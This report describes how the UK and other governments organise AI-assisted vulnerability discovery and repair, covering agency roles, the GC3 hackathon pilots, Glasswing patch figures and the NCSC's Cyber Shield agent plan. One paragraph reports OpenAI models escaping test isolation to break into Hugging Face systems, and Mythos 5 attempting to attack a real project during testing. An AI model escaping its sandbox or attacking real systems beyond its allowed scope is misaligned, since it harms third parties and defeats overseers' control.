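# How governments organise AI-enabled cyber defence of the public sector

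## Cyber agencies, science departments and AI evaluation institutes

AI-enabled cyber defence of the public sector is the use of AI models to find and fix weaknesses in government computer systems, from benefit websites to ministries' internal networks. Most of these weaknesses are vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its setup that an attacker could use. Automatic scanners have looked for them for decades. In 2026 governments began to use frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for the same work. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that, during a British pilot in June 2026, these models followed flaws from one service into another, which traditional scanners cannot do. Attackers can use the same ability, so governments have reason both to adopt these models and to worry about them.

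### Three jobs

Defending government systems with AI means running models over government code and dealing with the problems they find. Testing means measuring what a new model can do, including whether it can carry out an attack, preferably before its developer releases it (pre-deployment testing). An official or body, the risk owner, must also set policy, decide how much exposure the government will tolerate, find the money to reduce it, and answer to parliament or the public when an attacker gets in.

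Testers, defenders and risk owners need different kinds of evidence. Testers want to know the most a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off and inside an artificial network. Defenders need to know how well the model works on their own code, much of it old and poorly documented, and a test score is a weak guide to that. The UK Government said it set up its pilot because good benchmark results do not necessarily lead to real vulnerabilities being found and fixed. Risk owners need to know which vulnerabilities remain unfixed and what damage would result if someone exploited them.

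An agency can also receive access to a model before the government has set rules for using it. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) received full access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the White House had not yet set clear parameters for how the agency should use it. His sources were anonymous, but the order of events is plausible because a company can grant access in a day and policy takes longer to set.

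### Three kinds of body

A cyber agency is the national body that gives technical advice on computer security and handles serious attacks. It employs people who have dealt with live intrusions and know how attackers behave. Its powers vary by country. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) mostly advises, while the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must follow.

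How much a cyber agency keeps secret depends on whether it belongs to an intelligence service. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so it can draw on classified intelligence about attackers but can say little in public about its sources and methods. An intelligence service may also break into foreign networks, which gives it a motive to keep some vulnerabilities secret. The same motive exists when intelligence services use AI. The Financial Times reported on 4 June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. Other governments keep the cyber agency outside the intelligence services. CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and India's agency, CERT-In, belongs to the IT ministry.

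A science department is the ministry responsible for science, technology or industry policy. Its staff are mainly policy officials, economists and programme managers. Its strengths are its budget, its role in drafting laws and a minister who answers for the results, but it can seldom order another ministry to repair a server. It works more openly than a cyber agency, through consultations and published strategies, and fewer of its staff handle classified material. Many governments gave AI policy to this kind of ministry because they first saw AI as a research and industry matter.

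AI evaluation institutes are the newest of these bodies. They test models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and many began as "AI safety institutes". Examples include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards body. The institutes hire machine-learning researchers who can build a test and tell whether a model failed it because it lacked the ability or only because it lacked the right tools. They usually have little legal power and depend on developers being willing to share models early. They keep some information secret for commercial reasons, such as details of unreleased products, and some for security, because a detailed account of how a model completed an attack could help attackers.

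Responsibilities are not divided neatly between these bodies. The British pilot of June 2026 was a modest project, but it involved a cyber agency, a science department and an evaluation institute. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which led the pilot, was a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a ministry that the government abolished the following month. AISI's specialists worked alongside the centre, and the departments whose code was under review supplied teams and made the repairs.

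Secrecy rules affect what such a project can attempt. The British teams began with code that departments had already published, which they could send to an AI company with little further review. CERT-In did not have this option for sensitive systems. The Indian Express reported that the agency limited its first experiments with Mythos to small datasets because officials did not want large amounts of government and infrastructure data on servers it did not control. The US government went further in at least one test, in which Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to a US official cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026).

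### From finding to fixing

Someone must validate each possible flaw that a scan finds by reproducing it and checking that an attacker could reach it. They must then decide which flaws to fix first, because a flaw in a public login page matters more than the same flaw on an isolated test machine. Triage covers both steps. Remediation means repairing the flaw or removing the exposure in another way, such as taking the system off the internet. When the flaw is in software that many organisations share, remediation takes longer because every user must install the patch. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre treats discovery as one part of a longer process of prioritisation, validation, remediation and reporting, and advises organisations to have that process in place if they want any benefit from AI discovery (NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026)).

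In a hypothetical ministry, an AI scan over one weekend produces 400 findings. The security team can check 40 a week, so checking them all takes ten weeks. If the 20 worst flaws are scattered at random among the findings, about ten will still be unexamined after five weeks. If one finding in four is real, the team passes ten real flaws a week to the engineers who maintain the services. The engineers can fix five a week, so they finish the last repair roughly twenty weeks after the scan. A model that finished the scan in an hour would save two days. A filter that removed 200 false alarms before human review would halve the checking time, but the last repair would still come at around week twenty because the engineers could still fix only five flaws a week.

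Published figures also show that far fewer flaws have been patched than found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, covers the company's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, including some it had not checked because the maintainers had asked for raw reports. Of the reported flaws, 75 had been patched.

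Anthropic explained that last number partly by noting that most reports were recent and that maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. But it also conceded that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed was still wide in early September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 202, or 0.8 per cent, as fixed. However, only about 2,500 of the findings had reached a maintainer who could fix them. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger, but on either count maintainers had fixed fewer than one in five of the flaws they knew about. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data for prioritising vulnerabilities, so he has an interest in concluding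 that triage is hard. His comparison of severity ratings still suggests that Claude overstates severity. Among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. A ministry that used Claude's ratings to order its work would find nearly everything marked urgent.

AI speeds up discovery much more than validation or repair because many copies of a model can search code at once, at low cost. The British pilot produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, about £32 each. Validation requires facts that are often missing from the code, such as whether another control already blocks the attack. A repair changes a service that people are using, so somebody has to test it, schedule it and take responsibility if it breaks. AI can draft the patch, but people still have to approve it.

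Code ownership also affects how quickly vulnerabilities are patched. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, many more than the open-source maintainers did. Anthropic attributed this largely to the businesses repairing their own code. By that logic, a government should be fastest at patching software it wrote and slowest at patching products it bought, because it must wait for the supplier to fix them. Customers are also slow to install fixes once suppliers release them. GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026) cites a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a vulnerability that attackers were known to be exploiting.

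Not every unfixed flaw is an emergency. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI had discovered, which is about the usual rate (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Identifying the few vulnerabilities likely to be attacked is therefore more useful than reducing the total number. The UK's NCSC warned in May that finding vulnerabilities could leave an organisation worse off if it had no process for handling them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

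The time available is also shrinking. For serious flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing, down from 90, because it expects that another model will probably find the same flaw soon (Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026)). The company will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. The invented ministry has a ten-week queue, so some of its weaknesses would be made public before it had checked them.

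### Why 2026 made the division of labour urgent

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of large technology and security companies, in an initiative called Project Glasswing, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers got comparable models. It said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse of such a model. It also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. Access widened in stages, and by 1 December a successor, Mythos 5.2, was open to vetted cyber teams across the US public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

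Some specialists doubted that the model was exceptional. The security writer Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that it found vulnerabilities better than its rivals and complained that Anthropic would not release the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). The Australian Signals Directorate, which is also the country's cyber agency, cited research in which cheap models that anyone can download reproduced many of the Anthropic model's discoveries (iTnews, *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*). If these doubts are justified, the restriction gave defenders less time than Anthropic hoped, and governments had even more reason to assign responsibilities quickly.

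In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during the company's internal cyber tests and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)). OpenAI commissioned two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but limited their review to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In another July test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried and failed to attack a real software project. AISI and Anthropic published their findings on that case in October, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026).

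Until then, a government could treat model testing as research and cyber defence as operations, and assign them to separate ministries. Then an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction, turned a test into an intrusion. The people who understood the model and the people responsible for responding to intrusions worked in different kinds of institution.

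### Four questions for every case

The cases that follow differ in their institutions and in how much their governments have disclosed. The same four questions apply to each.

- Who owns the risk? When a ministry leaves a known flaw open, responsibility could lie with the head of that ministry, with a central security unit or with the minister in charge of cyber policy. A cyber agency that only gives advice does not normally answer for a ministry that ignores it.
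- Who tests the models? It matters whether the tester has a right to see a model before release or only an invitation, and whether the results reach the people who defend government networks.
- Who gets access to them? Governments do not settle this alone. Under the rules that Anthropic announced in October 2026, it reviews applicants for its least restricted tier together with the US government, Todd reports. In RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank, Aybars Tuncdogan warned that a supplier's policies or another country's export controls could cut off a tool on which the UK had come to rely. That happened to Anthropic's customers in June, when US export controls forced it to suspend access to Mythos 5 until the end of the month.
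- Who fixes what is found? The body that runs the scan rarely controls the system with the flaw. The repair may fall to a ministry's engineers, a contractor or an unpaid maintainer abroad, and the authority to make any of them hurry differs from country to country.

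## United Kingdom: the Government Cyber Unit and its frontier AI pilots

On 3 June 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, moved responsibility for the cyber security of the public sector from the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of the British government, to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Starmer told Parliament in *Machinery of Government* (2025) that the change would bring cyber security expertise into the Government Digital Service, which builds websites and shared platforms for the rest of government. The digital service had moved to DSIT 11 months earlier, in Labour's first big reorganisation after the election (Smith, *DSIT takes on responsibility for government cybersecurity*).

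Security staff therefore moved to the same ministry as the engineers. When both groups work in one ministry, security staff can report a weak login page to a colleague who can fix it, rather than to another department. This helps only with systems the ministry runs itself, and most government systems belonged to other ministries.

The Cabinet Office kept its Government Security Group, which oversees protective security, including guarding buildings and vetting staff. Bella Powell ran the cyber work before and after its move to DSIT. UK Parliament's record of a Public Accounts Committee hearing before the transfer lists her as cyber director in the Government Security Group. By January 2026 she led DSIT's new Government Cyber Unit as the government's chief information security officer, its most senior computer security official.

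### Why the government needed a new plan

In 2022 the government set a target for every government organisation to be able to withstand known vulnerabilities and known attack methods by 2030. DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan*, published on 6 January 2026, acknowledged that this was "not achievable" by that date. AI models are most useful for finding unknown vulnerabilities, and they arrived when the government was already behind on the easier task of defending against known ones.

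DSIT rated the cyber risk to the public sector as "critically high". Part of its evidence came from GovAssure, a scheme that checks how well departments protect their systems. The first year of checks found widespread weakness in basic tasks, including monitoring, incident planning, and tracking equipment and software. Poor tracking limits AI scanning, because staff can only point a model at systems they know about.

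DSIT also estimated that 28 per cent of the government's technology was legacy, meaning old systems that modern security measures often cannot protect. An AI model may well find a flaw in such a system, but the supplier may have stopped issuing patches years ago. The department using the system then has to isolate or replace it, which costs far more than a scan.

Recent attacks had shown the damage that weak systems could cause. An attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals, delayed more than 11,000 appointments and contributed to the death of a patient, according to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026). Another exposed personal data held by the Legal Aid Agency and disrupted its digital processing of applications and bills. In January 2026, the British Library was still recovering from a ransomware attack in October 2023.

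DSIT blamed these failures partly on unclear responsibilities for cyber risk at every level of government. It also wrote that leaders did not know how exposed their organisations were. Much of the plan therefore deals with accountability. DSIT's table of risks listed the spread of generative AI as a danger for the centre to manage, and five months later DSIT staff were using generative AI to look for flaws.

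### The Government Cyber Unit and GC3

The plan backed the Government Cyber Unit with more than £210 million of central funding. The unit sets mandatory security policy, checks whether departments follow it, and runs or commissions services that many organisations can share. It can make proven shared services compulsory. Its cyber uplift team sends small groups of specialists into organisations that lack the skills to repair their own systems, though the host organisation stays responsible for the repair.

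The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), the unit's operational part, coordinates the response when a threat, vulnerability or incident affects several departments. DSIT and the NCSC sponsored it jointly, so policy officials and intelligence-service specialists worked in one team. The NCSC kept the lead on incidents of national importance and continued to give the unit technical advice.

The Government Cyber Unit's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) has three phases. In the first, the unit sets up its governance, standards and first services. According to the plan's summary for security staff, this phase runs to March 2027. From April 2027 to April 2029, the unit is to expand those services while departments carry out costed improvement plans. The last phase starts in April 2029 and has no end date.

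MacColl, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), saw more urgency than before but doubted that the measures and the funding could make a difference. The plan partly supports his doubt about the funding, because its £210 million goes to the central effort, while the minister writes in the foreword that departments "must urgently invest" in replacing old systems. Ministries that also have to pay for hospitals, prisons or benefits therefore face the largest bill.

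### Who answers for a hospital's computers

If a hospital trust leaves a flaw in its appointment system, its chief executive is personally accountable for that risk under the January plan. The trust answers to its lead government department, the Department of Health and Social Care, through the department's existing oversight of the health service. The department must decide how much cyber risk the health sector may carry, check how trusts perform against that limit, and report the sector's risk along with its own.

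If hundreds of trusts use the same appointment system, the flaw becomes a government-wide risk, because an attacker could exploit it everywhere at once. The health department must then escalate it through the Government Cyber Unit to the permanent secretary of DSIT, the ministry's most senior civil servant. The plan made that official the Government Technology Risk Owner, who is responsible for the cyber risks that no single organisation could manage. Attacks by foreign states and failures of a major supplier are also government-wide risks. Insider threats and badly configured software normally stay with the organisation concerned.

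The permanent secretary chairs the Technology Risk Group, which questions department heads about their cyber risks and advises the Civil Service Operations Board. The board decides how much cyber risk the government as a whole will accept. A department that handles its risks badly has to explain itself to the group, and the board can take the matter further.

An agency in DSIT's group, such as the Met Office, the national weather service, follows a similar route through the ministry that sponsors it. DSIT (2026) explained in its accounting officer system statement of 14 July that such an agency has its own accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending. The agency manages its own risks, and a sponsor team in the ministry passes serious ones to senior officials. Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, answered personally to Parliament for how the ministry and most of its agencies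 used public money.

These arrangements make it easier for central government to gather information from public bodies than to direct them. DSIT's permanent secretary could set policy and demand explanations, but the heads of other ministries were his equals and controlled their own budgets. A hospital's chief executive still had to choose between a new server and a new scanner. The British government could only recommend that the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland follow the plan for the services they run.

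This account covers January to July 2026. The government abolished DSIT that July, and by October the cyber minister was in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

### A month of hackathons

GC3 held weekly in-person hackathons over a month to use frontier models on government code. Nine government organisations took part, with specialists from the NCSC and AISI. GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. Each week, it reviewed what had worked and built on it. The UK Government published the results on 12 June 2026.

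The teams scanned only public repositories, where departments publish their source code online. British policy is to publish new code unless there is a specific reason to keep it closed. This lets departments reuse one another's work, but attackers can also read the code, so it is worth finding flaws early.

Departments check code closely before they publish it, so the published code examined in the hackathons is an unusual sample. Closed code may well contain more flaws, since fewer outsiders have read it and some of it is much older. It may also be harder for a model to understand, but the hackathons could not establish either point.

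The UK Government said that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had brought a jump in cyber capability, but it did not list the models the teams used. One department built its tools for Claude, so at least one team used an Anthropic model.

### How the teams built their tools

One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Judging by the names, the early agents selected suspicious code and checked whether the problem was real, the tracer followed it through the program, and the judge decided how serious it was. Each agent looked for faults in the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered a finding's rating after discovering a backup mechanism. A member of the team then checked every line, confirmed that the system was exposed and removed the remaining false alarms.

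This design addresses a common weakness of language models, which can convincingly describe a flaw that does not exist. A second agent instructed to disagree may catch the mistake, but it may also miss the same things as the first, particularly if both run on the same model. The final human check therefore remained necessary.

Another team began with traditional scanners. Gitleaks looks for passwords and keys left in code, Trivy for software components with known vulnerabilities, Semgrep for risky patterns in the code, and Hadolint for mistakes in the files used to package applications. The team combined the results into a ranked list of leads and gave it to a model, which read the source code using two public catalogues of software weaknesses, OWASP and CWE. Separate agents then checked whether minor findings could combine into one route of attack, and a final stage confirmed which findings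 were viable.

The scanners cost little to run and give the same results every time, so they can cover a great deal of code before the more expensive model starts. The model then assesses how the pieces fit together. Two flaws that look harmless alone can be serious in combination, for example if one reveals a username and the other allows unlimited guesses at the password. However, a ranked list of leads may cause the model to overlook code that the scanners did not flag.

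A third department turned an existing audit of hundreds of services across the organisation into five Claude Skills, which are packages of written instructions that the model loads for particular kinds of task. With the Skills, different staff could repeat the same checks on every repository and get consistent results. This may be the easiest of the designs to hand to another ministry, because it preserves what experienced reviewers know.

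### The flaw in GitHub Actions

The UK Government described one critical finding in detail. It concerned GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as testing new code when a programmer submits it. A repository behind an important government digital service contained some old GitHub Actions automation. An outsider could trigger one of its jobs and make it run code they had chosen. The usual protection against unknown contributors did not apply because it covered a different way of starting the job.

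The attacker's code would have run on the machine running the job, where it might have read passwords and access tokens. The attacker could then have used these to alter proposed code changes, approve changes and mark an untrusted account as trusted. This also put the public service that depended on the repository at risk, because a government website will run whatever code its team appears to have approved.

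Reviewers can easily miss a flaw like this because the trigger, the handling of the text and the permissions may each look ordinary, and the danger appears only when someone traces how they connect. A model that can read a whole repository is well suited to tracing those connections. But the UK Government did not say which team found the flaw or how, so it is unclear whether a good conventional scanner would have found it too.

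### What £32 a finding buys

The £13,000 bill covered only tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. It averaged about £32 for each of the 407 findings, and about £1,400 for each of the nine organisations for the month. A specialist security tester can cost about £1,400 for a single day.

The figure excludes staff time. As a hypothetical example, if each organisation sent four staff for one day a week over four weeks, and a day of their time cost £400, this would add £57,600 and raise the cost to about £173 per finding. The time of the AISI and NCSC specialists and of the engineers who made the repairs would add more. Staff time was probably the largest cost of the project, but the UK Government gave no figure for it.

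The 407 findings also include both known and new issues. For the known ones, departments had other controls in place to block an attack. The UK Government did not publish how many findings were in each group, or how many were critical. If a quarter were both real and new, each of those would have cost about £128 in tokens, which is still cheap but four times the headline figure.

The pilot had no control group, and nobody published a comparison with ordinary scanners run alone over the same code, or with human testers given the same number of days without a model. The results therefore cannot show how many flaws the departments would have found without AI. The team that started with traditional scanners could have made a partial comparison by counting how many of its final findings were missing from the scanners' list.

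Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, made a stronger claim ten days before the results came out. He told a London conference that frontier models were finding vulnerabilities in government that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). Chichester is well placed to know, but his agency helped to run the project, and his claim can't be checked against the published figures because they don't include search times.

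The evidence on repairs is better, though limited. The UK Government reported that departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses and patched the critical and high-risk issues they judged exploitable. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407, but GovAssure had found that poor monitoring was common, and departments with poor monitoring might not notice an intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine later wrote that the government had patched the "over 400" flaws, which goes further than the government's own account. Departments may reasonably have left many of the minor flaws unpatched.

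### What GC3 learned

GC3 concluded that the way a team organised the work mattered more than its choice of model. The best results came when the model had a narrow task in a fixed series of steps, with a human expert checking anything important. AISI's research on code scanning supported the same conclusion, and GC3 thought the hackathons did too. If this is right, a ministry without access to the most restricted models can still do useful work, and it can change supplier without starting again.

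The hackathons provide only thin evidence for this finding. GC3 published no results by team or by model. A fair test would have run several models through one pipeline on the same repositories, then one model through several pipelines. GC3 instead offered the judgement of people who had watched the teams for a month. That deserves some weight, but the nine organisations also differed in code quality and staff skill. The finding also concerns reading source code, so it doesn't establish that models are equally close at breaking into a defended network.

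The teams also learned to triage. They did best when they chose their targets carefully and filtered out doubtful findings before a person saw them. Badly planned scans wasted money on code that hardly mattered and added to the queue for human checks. Each organisation had an average of about 45 findings over the month, or roughly ten a week, which a small team can examine line by line.

Repairs still went through each department's normal patching process. GC3 saw promise in using AI to write patches, but warned that prioritising, writing and reviewing them had to fit together without overwhelming the people involved. The pilot shortened the search for vulnerabilities, but its effect on how long systems stayed exposed is unknown because the UK Government published nothing on how long repairs took.

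### The claim of more than 1,000 vulnerabilities

In June GC3 announced a second phase with more departments, more models and closed code. The addition of closed code is the largest change. Before a department sends closed code to an AI company, it has to consider what an attacker could learn from the code and where the company will store it. The second phase will also include more old systems, and some of their flaws will have no patch. The cost per finding and the repair rate from the public repositories are unreliable guides to the second phase.

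The government gave a larger total on 12 October 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said two pilots had "identified and addressed over 1,000 vulnerabilities". Further down, the announcement called these vulnerabilities "potential" and added that the pilots had helped detect possible cyber threats. The press generally repeated the simpler version. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, for example, reported that the schemes had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities.

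The hackathons account for at most 407 of these. The source of the rest, about 600 or more, is uncertain because the Cabinet Office linked its claim to the account of the hackathons and did not name the other pilot alongside it.

The October claim may refer to an exercise at AISI, whose own staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for misconfigurations (unsafe settings) in the cloud platform on which the institute runs its research. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* calls GC3's project "a similar case study". But AISI examined a single platform, and the claim referred to systems across government. The claim may instead refer to the second phase of GC3's project, which was to cover more departments and more code. The reference to detecting threats fits neither exercise very well, because both looked for weaknesses rather than attackers. That reference may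 be to a pilot that the government has not described publicly.

The total is hard to interpret even if the missing pilot is identified. GC3 counted findings, including those that departments already knew about and had made safe. If all 407 findings are in the October total, "addressed" must cover flaws that needed no new work. Counting methods may also have differed between pilots. A hundred unsafe settings with one cause could be counted as a hundred vulnerabilities or as one.

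The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next step on the same day in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He, the cyber minister Baroness Lloyd and the security minister Dan Jarvis would jointly lead the "urgent use" of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Jarvis would also lead a wider programme against cyber attacks. *Minister on AI, comment* (Professional Security, 2026) places Lloyd in DCMS and Jarvis in the Home Office. In January the plan had named one official as the owner of government-wide cyber risk. Nine months later, three ministers shared the lead on the most visible part of the work. This may help them win cooperation from more departments, but it makes it harder to tell who is accountable if the work stalls.

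Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, told ITPro that the October package had no timetable and few firm commitments. She was mainly criticising its proposals on regulation and incident reporting.

### From 50 days to eight

Narayan also said in his speech that the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight. This figure is easy to confuse with the results of the pilots. Infosecurity Magazine quoted it just before reporting his announcement about frontier AI.

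The 84 per cent fall in repair time came from the Vulnerability Monitoring Service, which is separate from the frontier AI pilots. DSIT had already listed it as an existing service of the Government Cyber Unit in January 2026, months before GC3 published its results, and offered it as proof that the centre could deal with cyber risks for many organisations at once. The fall is therefore evidence for central monitoring and does not show whether frontier models speed up repairs.

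The shorter repair time may still be the more important result for the public sector. The hackathons found flaws at a low cost, but a flaw is dangerous until someone fixes it, and 42 days less exposure for each weakness is a large gain. The size of the gain depends on details that Narayan did not give in that remark, such as whether the figures are averages, which weaknesses they cover and when the 50-day measurement took place. A service that reports simple faults to organisations able to fix them quickly will record shorter repair times than one that deals with old hospital software.

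Eight days may also be too slow. After new AISI tests showed another rise in what models could attack, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, advised organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026), he also told them to take legacy systems offline if they could not scan, patch or monitor them properly. The government has legacy technology in more than a quarter of its estate, so following this advice could mean switching off systems that still run public services.

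## United Kingdom: Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive AI agents

Haigh's advice to fix flaws within hours leaves people little time to read a finding, agree on a repair and schedule it. In July 2026 he set out the NCSC's plan to hand much of this work to AI agents through a system called Cyber Shield, most of which did not yet exist. The agents would find weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, defend against intruders and eventually make repairs themselves.

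### From a speech to a blueprint

The idea became public on 22 April 2026 at the NCSC's annual conference in Glasgow. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Dan Jarvis said Britain would need AI that could find and fix vulnerabilities in its most critical networks without human help. He asked the frontier AI companies to develop it jointly with the government. He said the state would bring classified intelligence about attackers, and industry would bring engineers and speed. He gave no design or date. The name "national cyber shield" appeared the same day in Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*, but not in the speech itself.

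In a lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May, GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler said her agency had already developed a blueprint for the system (SecurityWeek, 2026). Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reported that the system would look for threats to energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services, and that GCHQ planned to have it running within five years.

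The NCSC published its outline of Cyber Shield on 7 July, with DSIT as its partner. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reported that the outline had no timeline and that the NCSC admitted some parts would need significant research progress.

### Red agents and blue agents

Large organisations have long employed "red teams", which attack their systems with permission, and "blue teams", which defend them. The NCSC wants AI agents to do both jobs. A red agent would look for ways into a system, while a blue agent would watch for intruders, contain them and fix the weaknesses that the red agent found.

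The design is federated, meaning that a hospital and a power company would each run agents on their own systems and keep authority over them, while the agents exchanged information. A single central system that could alter every network would be simpler to run, but an attacker who captured it could get into all of them. Federation reduces that danger but does not remove it. For example, a forged warning could lead blue agents across the country to block a legitimate service.

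The NCSC listed six functions that the system would need. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) described them in the most detail.

- **Reliable and explainable AI.** Organisations must be confident enough in the agents to let them make significant changes to live systems. Explanations would help an engineer see why an agent closed a connection, and reopen it if the agent was wrong.
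- **Federated agents.** The agents need secure communications and a way to prove their identity to one another.
- **Automated discovery and mitigation.** Agents would find flaws, then repair or contain them, in greater numbers than human teams can handle. Fully autonomous repair did not exist in July, according to The Record.
- **Sharing between organisations.** An agent that spotted an intruder in one network would send the details to agents elsewhere, so that they could detect and contain the same attack. The NCSC's Early Warning service already sends alerts to organisations, more than 50 million events in 12 months according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body.
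- **National scanning.** Automated scans would check important blocks of British internet addresses for exposed vulnerabilities, and the combined results would give a picture of the whole country's exposure. The NCSC already does some of this.
- **National mitigation.** Automated systems would quickly apply protections across the country, such as blocking malicious domains. An existing NCSC service is a partial model. It gives internet providers lists of malicious sites so that they can block access, as Say reported in *NCSC launches Share and Defend capability*.

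The other five functions are of limited use without the first. If agents across the country made 10,000 changes a day and 99.9 per cent were correct, ten changes a day would still be wrong, some of them perhaps in hospitals.

### One flaw, from scan to repair

The NCSC described the functions separately, so how they would fit together is partly guesswork. Suppose a water company has a serious flaw in its remote-access gateway, the device through which engineers log in from home. A national scan finds the gateway from what it exposes to the internet, without access to the company's network. The combined results show that 300 other organisations use the same product.

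The NCSC sends a warning to the company's agents, which check that it is genuine. A red agent then tests whether an attacker could get through the gateway. The company must authorise these tests and set limits on them beforehand, because a careless probe can crash old pumping equipment.

If the flaw is real, the blue agent could advise an engineer, block outside access to the gateway or install the supplier's patch. Blocking access would keep out attackers, but also an on-call engineer if a pump failed at night. The patch might need a restart. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* says system owners would have to authorise AI to make such changes. Afterwards, the red agent could repeat its test, and the company's agents could warn the other 300 organisations.

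Authorisation might mean that an engineer approves each change, or that the company gives the agent standing permission for certain kinds of change. Approving each change is safer, but repairs must then wait until an engineer is available. Only standing permission would allow the machine-speed defence that ministers and GCHQ described. It is unclear from press accounts of the July text which the NCSC meant.

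They also differ on who would control the agents in national operations. Computer Weekly wrote that agents would act either on behalf of the UK or under the authority of individual organisations. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the agents run national operations under the control of individual organisations. This would matter if the NCSC wanted all of those gateways closed immediately and one company refused, because that gateway would stay open if owners had the final say. If the NCSC could overrule them, its role would go well beyond the mostly advisory one it has now, and it would presumably need new legal powers. Haigh also said that government bodies or regulators might set the agents' limits, so a water regulator could perhaps require companies to allow certain emergency actions.

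The NCSC gave a more cautious answer in September. *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, begins with a security researcher's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker loses little by crashing a server, but a defender who crashes one has to explain it to everyone who was using it. Chismon therefore proposed estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky first. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reported that these are often tasks in which the AI only advises a person.

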